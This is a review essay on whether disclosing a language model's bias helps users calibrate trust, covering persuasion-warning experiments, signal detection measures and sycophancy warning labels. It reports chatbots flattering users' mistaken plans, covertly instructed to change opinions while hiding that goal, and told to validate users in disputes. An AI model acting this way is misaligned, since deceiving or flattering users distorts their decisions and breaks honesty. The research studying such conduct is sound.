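# Does Making a Model's Bias Visible Help Users Calibrate Their Trust in It?

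## What calibrated trust means and how experiments measure it

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a machine and how much the machine warrants it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, developed the idea for autopilots and factory controllers. It now applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can be biased towards the user's own opinion, a political side, or the goals of whoever operates them, or towards sounding more certain than the evidence allows. One common proposal is to make such a bias visible, in the hope that users will allow for it. Experiments can test whether they do, but the result can depend on what the experimenter measures.

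Suppose a woman has a student loan at 4% interest and a credit card debt at 22%. She tells a chatbot that she plans to put all her spare money towards the loan because it is the larger debt, and asks for its opinion. The chatbot replies that the plan shows real discipline. The plan is a mistake because an extra $100 paid on the loan saves her about $4 a year in interest, while the same amount paid on the card would save about $22.

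Knowing the chatbot's general record on money questions would help her use that reply sensibly, but only a little, because a model that answers most of them correctly may still agree with a user who has already stated a wrong answer. It would help more to know that the model tends to endorse whatever plan a user brings. Even then, she could not conclude that her plan is bad, since the model would have praised a good plan too. She needs a way to tell which answers the bias has distorted, or a way to avoid the bias, such as asking which debt to pay first without revealing her preference.

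### Trust, reliance and their failures

Bias here means a systematic tendency in a model's output towards something other than accuracy. In the debt case, the bias is sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes two user errors, misuse (relying too much on a machine) and disuse (neglecting a machine that would have helped). It traces much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both errors. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground.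 In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

With advice, the corresponding errors are overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). The woman with the two debts overrelies if she follows the chatbot's wrong advice. She would underrely if the chatbot told her to pay off the card first and she rejected this because she had heard that chatbots make things up.

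Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends not only on trust but also on workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in doing the job unaided. People therefore sometimes use a system they distrust or avoid one they trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a think-aloud and interview study with students, found that the students relied heavily on AI even though they described it as prone to invention, shallow reasoning and bad mathematics.

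Lee and See also distinguish calibration from resolution and temporal specificity, a distinction that later discussions of "calibrated trust" tend to blur. Calibration concerns the level of trust, where too high is overtrust and too low is distrust. Resolution concerns how finely trust follows differences in what the system can do, and temporal specificity concerns whether it follows them from moment to moment. Someone who puts 70% trust in every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time has exactly the right level of trust but no idea which answers to reject. She lacks discrimination, the ability to follow a model's right advice and reject its wrong advice.

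People can base trust on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). Purpose includes what older research on persuasion called a motive to lie, and it covers a good deal of bias. It may also be the hardest of the three to judge from experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with a model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and they were told the correct answer after each conversation. Students whose assistant had been wrong on all of the first four questions noticed its errors, rating their frequency at 5.6 out of 7. But they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely explanations, although instruction was the true one.

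### Three ways a bias becomes visible

A model's bias can become visible in three ways. The behaviour itself may be conspicuous, as when a chatbot gushes over a mediocre poem or drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The interface may attach a signal to each answer, such as model confidence, which is the model's stated probability of being right. Model confidence is well calibrated if answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. Or someone may disclose the bias in words. Users learn only that they are dealing with an AI under identity disclosure, that the model leans, or may lean, in a certain way under bias disclosure, and what someone has instructed the model to make them believe or do under intent disclosure.

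A sign that stays the same for every answer cannot by itself show a user which answers are wrong. The line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window, for example, appears with right and wrong answers alike. It may make her less willing to follow any answer, and it may prompt her to look harder. Confidence displays and effusive praise do vary between answers, but they help only to the extent that they vary with correctness.

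### Why lower trust is not better calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right. A user follows 63 of the right answers and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. Whenever she rejects an answer, she picks the other option, so she gets 63 + 9 = 72 questions right, compared with 70 if she had followed the model every time.

Now someone warns her about the model's bias. After warning A, she follows 49 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Her overreliance falls from 70% of the wrong answers to 40%, so an experimenter who measured only overreliance would call the warning a success. But she also rejects 21 right answers, up from 7, and her correct choices drop to 67. After warning B, she still follows 63 right answers but only 9 wrong ones, and her correct choices rise to 84.

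| | Before | After warning A | After warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 70) | 63 (90%) | 49 (70%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong answers followed (of 30) | 21 (70%) | 12 (40%) | 9 (30%) |
| All answers followed (of 100) | 84 | 61 | 72 |
| Correct choices (of 100) | 72 | 67 | 84 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.81 |
| Response bias, c | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.38 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The share of right advice that a person follows is the hit rate, H, and the share of wrong advice that she follows is the false alarm rate, F. Then

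d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282. Before any warning d′ is 1.282 − 0.524, or about 0.76. After warning A it is 0.524 + 0.253, about 0.78, which is practically the same. After warning B it is 1.282 + 0.524, about 1.81. The other measure, c, is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

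Warning A changed c substantially but left d′ unchanged. It produced general caution, making users less willing to follow the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, while warning B produced discrimination between right and wrong advice. General caution can still help when the model is weak. At the same rates of following, warning A would increase correct choices for any model that is right less than 60% of the time. For a model that is right on 40 questions of 100, correct choices would rise from 54 to 64. So whether a cautionary notice helps depends on how accurate the model is, which users often don't know.

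Measured rates suggest that people usually discriminate poorly between correct and wrong advice, however cautious they are. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Where people and the AI disagreed, people adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and its wrong advice 20% of the time. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which is too cautious given that the AI was right in 77% of cases. Jones and colleagues found people much readier to follow advice. In their first experiment, which used the questions students felt least sure about, students came round to the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. When a later experiment used questions on which people felt confident, the rates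 were 78% and 63%, for a d′ of about 0.44. It is not surprising that a fluent chatbot arguing for its answer draws more compliance than a bare prediction on a screen. A warning that only adds caution might help the chatbot's users, but it would probably harm the people in the pooled datasets.

### What the common outcomes can show

Researchers can measure trust inexpensively with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, and short-form scores predict whether people intend to rely on the system. According to the review, a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement.

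Self-reported trust is also only loosely linked to behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on conversational AI, the only kind of trust that predicted reliance was trust in the system's competence, and its standardised coefficient (0.21) was less than half that of people's prior opinion (0.48). In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who had used an always-wrong assistant rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although they had just adopted its answer on 61% of final questions. Part of that figure reflects the choice of questions, because students this unsure of their answers would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. On questions where people felt confident, the rate fell to 21%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The questionnaire therefore matched behaviour fairly well when people were confident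 in their own answers, but poorly when they were unsure.

A fall in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that a disclosure has worked. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using language models for health questions. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Zhou and colleagues point out that lower trust can lead people to avoid the models. That confidence is also self-reported, and people can be confident but wrong about when to rely on a model. The experiment did not score reliance itself, partly because people looking up health information usually can't check the answer, which makes appropriate reliance hard to define.

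Counting how often people follow advice measures behaviour directly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which eight reported how often users agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. In the worked example, the rate of following falls from 84 to 61 after warning A and only to 72 after warning B, so warning A looks stronger by this measure even though it is the worse warning. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, concludes more generally that researchers cannot infer calibration from use, acceptance or delegation alone.

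Records of real conversations have the same gap. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. This helps show what people do outside a laboratory, but not whether they challenged the wrong answers or the right ones, or what they believed when they said nothing.

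Decision accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, compares users' decisions with the correct answers. But it depends on users' caution and the model's quality as well as on discrimination, as the 60% threshold for warning A shows. It also depends on users' own knowledge, as does d′ when experimenters compute it over all answers. Someone who never looks at the advice and is right 80% of the time alone will appear to follow 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68.

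For that reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used a two-step design, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. The experimenter then looks at the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible results. A user who was right and got wrong advice either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or switches (overreliance). A user who was wrong and got right advice either switches (correct AI reliance) or doesn't (incorrect self-reliance). Of the standard measures, this is by far the best for telling discrimination from coincidence.

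This measure misses the harm sycophancy does when a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong answer. The woman with the two debts kept her wrong answer after the chatbot agreed with it. Her case isn't counted because the advice never conflicted with her answer and she never switched. To detect the harm, an experimenter needs either a comparison group that gets neutral advice or none, or a record of how sure she was before and after the chatbot praised her.

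All of these scores require a right answer, but many of the biases people worry about most concern questions that have none. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)* makes this point about personal and moral advice, and it also holds for much of politics. Persuasion experiments on such topics usually measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after they talk to a model instructed to change their minds. This method measures influence well. If half the participants talk to a left-leaning model and half to a right-leaning one, the gap that opens between the two groups shows how much the models' lean influenced them, and a warning that shrinks the gap has reduced that influence. But the gap cannot show whether people's trust is calibrated, because some of the model's arguments may have been sound, and rejecting a sound argument because it came from a biased source is also a mistake.

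There are three main views about what happens when a model's bias is revealed. The first is that people correct for the bias once they know about it, discounting the model's advice where it is biased and still using the rest. The second is that people can recognise a bias, and even resent it, but still be influenced by the model about as much as before. The third is that disclosing the bias can leave people worse off than not disclosing it, because they reject good advice along with the bad or trust the source more for being open.

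## The view that people correct for a bias once it is disclosed

If the woman with the two debts learned that a lender had instructed her chatbot to recommend its consolidation loan, she would probably stop treating the recommendation as neutral. She might still take the loan, but she would first compare interest rates and consider what the chatbot had left out. Those who expect disclosure to work think most users would do something similar. In their view, people have a lifetime of practice with salespeople, campaigners and friends who want a favour, so they can allow for a model's bias once they know about it.

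The view also has practical appeal. A regulator who requires disclosure does not have to decide which political arguments are sound or forbid anyone to make them, and users who want to hear a one-sided case still can. Disclosure takes only a few sentences before a conversation.

### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Their model describes how consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. A consumer who spots a sales tactic may revise her opinion of the product, the seller or both. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, write that the model has since grown in importance and inspired research well beyond advertising.

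Such knowledge helps people only when they realise they need it. A reader might take a magazine article for journalism, but the words "paid for by" at the top may lead her to read it as an advertisement. Those words would make little difference on a billboard, because everybody already recognises a billboard as advertising. The model therefore predicts that a disclosure will change people's responses when it gives them new information about someone's purpose, and will do very little otherwise.

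Psychologists have tested a related idea since at least 1961. In a forewarning experiment, the researcher warns some participants that a message will oppose their view or try to change it, then delivers the message to everyone. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 such comparisons and found that warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones by 0.38 standard deviations. Seven comparisons with people who received no message suggest that warned participants still moved towards the message, by about 0.21 standard deviations, although this estimate is less certain.

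The effect of warnings depended heavily on whether people had a reason and a chance to think. In six experiments, researchers varied how much the topic mattered to participants, in several cases by telling students that their university would introduce an unwelcome policy either immediately or years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on topics that mattered to participants and by 0.01 on topics that did not. The effect also disappeared when researchers gave participants an unrelated task between the warning and the message.

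Two experiments that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977 help explain what people do with the time between a warning and a message. Warned participants wrote down their thoughts before the message arrived, and these tended to support their own position and oppose the one they were about to hear. According to Wood and Quinn, the warned participants ended up about 0.75 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who received neither the warning nor the message.

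The forewarning results also support, less directly, the prediction that a disclosure has to be informative. Wood and Quinn argue that a warning alerts people to a threat to their existing attitudes and so gives them a reason to prepare a defence. Someone who already expects the threat presumably gains little from another warning. Warnings that gave the persuader's intention, the position or both did not differ detectably in their effect on later resistance (the reductions were 0.45, 0.42 and 0.39 standard deviations). People could tell from any of these warnings that a challenge was coming. Warnings that named only the topic gave no such indication, and the few experiments that tried them found no detectable effect on attitudes before the message.

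### Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, and disclosing what it is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, applied the prediction to conversations with a language model. In late July 2026 they asked 1,500 UK adults to rate their attitude to one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each person then talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and answered the same questions again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The server that ran it had no information about participants' groups, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

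The groups differed only in the pages surrounding the chat. The control group saw a plain chat window. The identity group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which they had to keep on screen for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the chat. The intent group saw the same card with added text saying that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion and naming the position it would argue for. The text also quoted the main instructions, described the method and disclosed that the chatbot was told not to mention its goal.

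| | No disclosure | Identity disclosure | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Participants who knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Participants who wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Feeling of having been deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

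The intent disclosure cut the chatbot's influence by about half, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. Compared with the identity group, people in the intent group were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and reported arguing back more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. These reactions roughly match the persuasion knowledge model. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured them after the attitudes, so they cannot show that arguing back caused the smaller shift. The intent group also wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0), so people had not simply lost interest in the conversation.

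The identity disclosure made no practical difference. An ordinary significance test could not have established this, because it can also find no difference when the sample is too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. To conclude that the effect was negligible, they had to reject two hypotheses: that the disclosure lowered persuasion by at least 3.7 points, and that it raised persuasion by at least that much.

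After adjustment for people's starting attitudes and the issue they discussed, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The two test statistics are therefore

(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.06  and  (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 2.96.

Both test statistics are well above 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the effect, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, lies entirely within the limits. The label might still have changed persuasion by a point or two, but that is small compared with the shift of about 13 points.

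The most likely reason the label failed is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the control group, which saw no label, 98% said that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% said they remembered a label. People in the identity group had noticed theirs, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards.

The label might also have failed with people who did not already know the information, because it may not matter to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier results that suggest this. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations persuaded people about equally whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. If the information does not matter to people, a disclosure has to tell them about the source's purpose, not just something new. People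 who hold the view that users correct for a disclosed bias can accept this, because persuasion knowledge is knowledge of a persuader's goals and tactics.

It is harder to say how much people learned from the intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and even the control group rated their awareness of a persuasion attempt at about 4.6 out of 7. The intent disclosure raised that rating by 0.57 points, but it probably confirmed what many people already suspected.

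The card also told people the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim, and the experiment did not test the effect of each separately. Learning about the orders might cause distrust by itself, in which case a similar card would have less effect for a chatbot that had no such orders.

### What European law requires

These results bear on Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, days after the experiment ended. It requires an identity disclosure from providers of chatbots and other systems meant to interact directly with people, who must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. The article does not prescribe a particular design, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made their label hard to miss, so a more prominent notice with the same content would probably not do much better against a persuasive chatbot.

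Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers draw on Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to be identifiable as such and to name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic behind the selection. The regulation does not govern chatbots, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying its reasoning to them in addition to Article 50. The card in their experiment went further than the regulation by quoting the persuader's instructions, but it did not name a sponsor. The experiment therefore supports disclosing intent but did not test the regulation's requirements.

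Article 50 may still be useful for other purposes. The experiment did not cover AI-generated posts in social media feeds, for example, where people may not know that an AI wrote the text.

An intent disclosure also works only if the operator is honest, and operators have a reason not to be. People in the intent group found the campaign's methods less acceptable than the identity group did, and were more willing to support penalties against the campaign. A campaign that voluntarily disclosed its intentions would lose both influence and goodwill, while a dishonest one could publish harmless instructions and use different ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

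### A warning about language models in general

A campaign that wants to hide its purpose will not publish its instructions, so it matters whether a warning can work without them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that anyone could show to users of any model. The warning, a bias disclosure rather than an intent disclosure, explained in four sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

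Orchinik and Rand ran two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. In Study 1, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional appeals. In Study 2, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some participants in Study 2 also learned which answer the model would push in their conversation, which turned the warning into an intent disclosure. The model argued against the participant's starting position, but for people near the middle of the scale, Orchinik and Rand chose the direction at random.

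Across both studies, the warnings reduced belief change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but that percentage is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warnings reduced belief change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while unwarned participants moved by 8.4 points on average. The reduction then looks closer to a quarter than a half, although the two averages come from separate calculations that weight the topics differently.

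The percentage may also be too low. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. The model usually pushed people toward milder answers too, so some of the movement among unwarned participants was probably drift that no warning could have prevented. The comparison between warned and unwarned people remains sound because participants were randomly assigned to see the warning. It supports a substantial reduction, but not a precise figure of one half.

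In Study 2, the general warning reduced belief change by 3.2 points, and the specific warning, which named the direction of persuasion, reduced it by 3.5. The difference was not detectable, but the study tested only for a difference, not for equivalence. A rough calculation from the result gives a margin of about three points either way on that difference, nearly as large as the effect of either warning, so the study could have missed a real advantage for the specific warning.

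Still, there is good reason to expect the advantage to be small. After a message or two, anyone can see which side the model is arguing for, so the specific warning added little new information. If the same holds for the British experiment, most of the warning's effect may have come from the plain statement that the chatbot had instructions to change people's opinions, rather than from the details about its position and method.

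### Warnings about errors where there is a right answer

The task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) had correct answers, unlike the political questions in the studies above. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 pictures. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had a 60/40 split of cells in the same direction. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

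In Experiment 1, one group of students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another learned that 80% were correct, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. Experiments 2 and 3 used a general notice that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. Experiment 3 also included a group who saw the notice but received no recommendations. The table gives error rates, with those for Experiment 2 averaged over its two versions of the task.

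| | Pictures on which the AI was wrong | Equally close pictures on which it was right | The AI's problem pictures, once it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Exp. 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Exp. 1: told nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Exp. 2: warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Exp. 2: not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Exp. 3: warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Exp. 3: not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
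| Exp. 3: warned, no AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Experiment 2 is the best evidence here that people correct for a bias once it is disclosed. Warned participants followed far less of the AI's wrong advice and made no more mistakes where its advice was right, so they were telling wrong advice from right rather than becoming more cautious overall. Experiment 1 shows a similar pattern, but the only reliable difference was between the students told "20% wrong" and those told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

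The notice was the same for all 60 pictures, so it probably worked by giving people a reason to look at the picture before accepting the label above it. Looking was usually enough to get the answer right, as the unassisted group's low error rates show. If we score that group as though they had followed advice they never saw, their d′ on the close pictures is 2.9, compared with 2.1 for warned users and 2.3 for unwarned ones. Discrimination in this task therefore depends largely on people's own eyesight. A warning that prompts people to check evidence they can judge for themselves should help them, but a voter talking to a chatbot about trade policy, or a patient asking about a drug, often has no such evidence available.

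Even in this favourable setting, the benefit was unreliable. Experiment 3 used the same notice again, and while the AI was on, warned participants followed its wrong advice nearly as often as unwarned ones (32% against 35%). Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped later, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned participants differed significantly from the unassisted group. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and that comparison is the direct test of the warning. They also acknowledge that earlier studies had mixed results. In one, by Vered and colleagues (2023), participants followed the AI's wrong advice even though they knew its advice was not always correct.

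Warned users also did worse than people who had no AI. In Experiment 3, the assisted groups made errors on about 6% of the 60 pictures, with or without a warning, and the unassisted group on about 3%. The AI helped on the close pictures where it was right, but it misled people more than it helped them. By the end, more than 80% of the unwarned users had noticed that it made mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. They still followed about a third of its wrong advice.

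### Resistance without discrimination

The main objection to the two persuasion studies is that they show users resisting a chatbot's arguments, but don't show whether users can tell a biased account from a balanced one. In both studies, the chatbot argued for one side in every group, and nobody received the same warning about a chatbot that gave a balanced account. A user who corrects carefully for a bias would therefore produce the same result as one who resists whatever she hears.

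People moved by 6.3 points after the intent disclosure. If a fair summary of the evidence on both sides would also have moved them by about 6 points, the disclosure left them about where they should be. If a fair summary would have moved them by 10 points, they overcorrected, and if it would not have moved them at all, they were still too easily persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that read a fair summary, so their results fit all three possibilities.

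Defenders of disclosure can reply that some discount was clearly reasonable. An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's factual claims as accurate, but a chatbot can mislead with true statements if it omits equally true ones on the other side. A sensible listener should give facts less weight when she learns that someone selected them to persuade her. People also did not reject everything they heard, since their views still shifted half as much as before.

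This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the resistance went in a defensible direction. The forewarning research gives some reason to doubt that people resist selectively. If they did, a warning should protect them more against weak arguments than strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant relationship between argument strength and the effect of a warning, although they had so few studies that they could easily have missed one. They attribute the resistance to defensive thinking, in which people support their own view and look for objections to the other. Petty and Cacioppo's participants wrote down their objections before they heard the message, so they cannot have been responding to flaws in it.

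Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. They read this as a sign that the warnings worked against political persuasion in particular. The interval rules out a large fall in reported trust, but a person can rate AI in general the same as before and still resist every argument in the conversation she just had, including the good ones.

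An experiment to separate correction from resistance would have to vary the quality of the chatbot as well as the warning. Some people would talk to a model that gives a slanted case and others to one that gives a sound case, and only some people in each group would see the warning. If people correct for bias, the warning should greatly reduce the slanted model's influence and leave most of the sound model's influence intact. Orchinik and Rand call for work on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general, and for tests of how warnings affect beneficial persuasion.

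Even a favourable result would not apply to some biases. Both persuasion studies used a model instructed to change people's minds, and at least in the British one, people who knew this argued back more. The chatbot that praised the woman's repayment plan gave her nothing to argue against, and a tendency to flatter may not appear in any instructions an operator could publish.

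## The view that people are swayed even by a bias they recognise

Suppose the woman with the two debts knows her chatbot flatters everyone. She reads its praise for her repayment plan, decides it would have praised any plan, and gives the praise no weight as evidence. She may still feel better about the plan than she did before she asked. People who hold this view think this happens often. Recognising a bias changes a person's judgement of the source, but it may not undo the effect the source has already had on their mood, choices or words.

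On this view, disclosing a model's bias will lower people's opinion of the model but change their beliefs and decisions much less. Some of the evidence for this view predates chatbots.

### Insincere flattery and disclosed defaults

Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, gave people a leaflet in which a shop complimented their taste in clothes and invited them to buy there. The motive was obvious, and people discounted the compliment when they had time to think. But their quick, automatic reaction to the shop stayed favourable, and it influenced later choices more than their considered opinion did. Chan and Sengupta describe this as holding two attitudes at once. If chatbot users do the same, a warning could correct their considered attitude without changing their automatic one.

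Defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing, also seem to influence people who have been told about them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form came with answers already selected. Some people were told about this before filling it in, while others were told afterwards and could then revise their choices. The defaults influenced both groups. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found that a preset amount raised contributions to cutting carbon emissions. Telling people that the preset amount might influence them, explaining its purpose, or doing both made no significant difference.

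The experiments on defaults support the view less than they appear to. Someone with no firm preference loses little by keeping a default she knows about, so keeping it may be a sensible choice rather than a failure to correct for a bias. The same can't be said of someone who feels surer that she behaved well because a flatterer praised her.

### Biased suggestions in the user's own writing

An autocomplete suggestion works a little like a default, because the writer can accept a ready-made phrase with one key. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

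Several of the same researchers later tested whether a warning would help. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, one received pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from an AI assistant, and one read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot explain the shift.

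In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others learned about it right after. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in opinion. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a warning to work because people in the first experiment had mostly failed to notice the bias.

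In an interview for Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci described three possible mechanisms. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinions from what they wrote, as an observer would. Or writing on one side may make that side's arguments easier to recall. Each would partly explain why learning about the bias afterwards did not help, since someone who discounts a slanted assistant still remembers writing, for example, an essay in favour of fracking.

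These mechanisms cannot fully explain the shift in attitudes, though, because it also occurred among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. That result is less certain than the main one, since those users chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the warned participants recognised the bias. *Sneaky*, in Science News Explores, reports that three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions found them reasonable and balanced. A warned participant who looked for bias and saw none may have concluded that the warning did not apply. In that case, the experiment shows that people can be told about a bias and still not see it, which is different from being swayed by a bias they recognise. The wording of the warnings may have contributed. The researchers modelled it on messages in real AI applications,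 according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Users have seen many such notices and may pay them little attention.

### A warning label on a flattering chatbot

The most direct test of the second view is Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants had been in a dispute, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. They discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The chatbot was also told not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about it.

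The four groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat. The first group saw no banner. The second saw an identity disclosure saying that the chatbot was an AI and not human. The third saw a bias disclosure: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the bias disclosure plus a sentence saying that this behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

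Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they thought they had been in the right, and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table gives differences from the group with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

| | Identity label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy label with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
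| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its answers | not significant | not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
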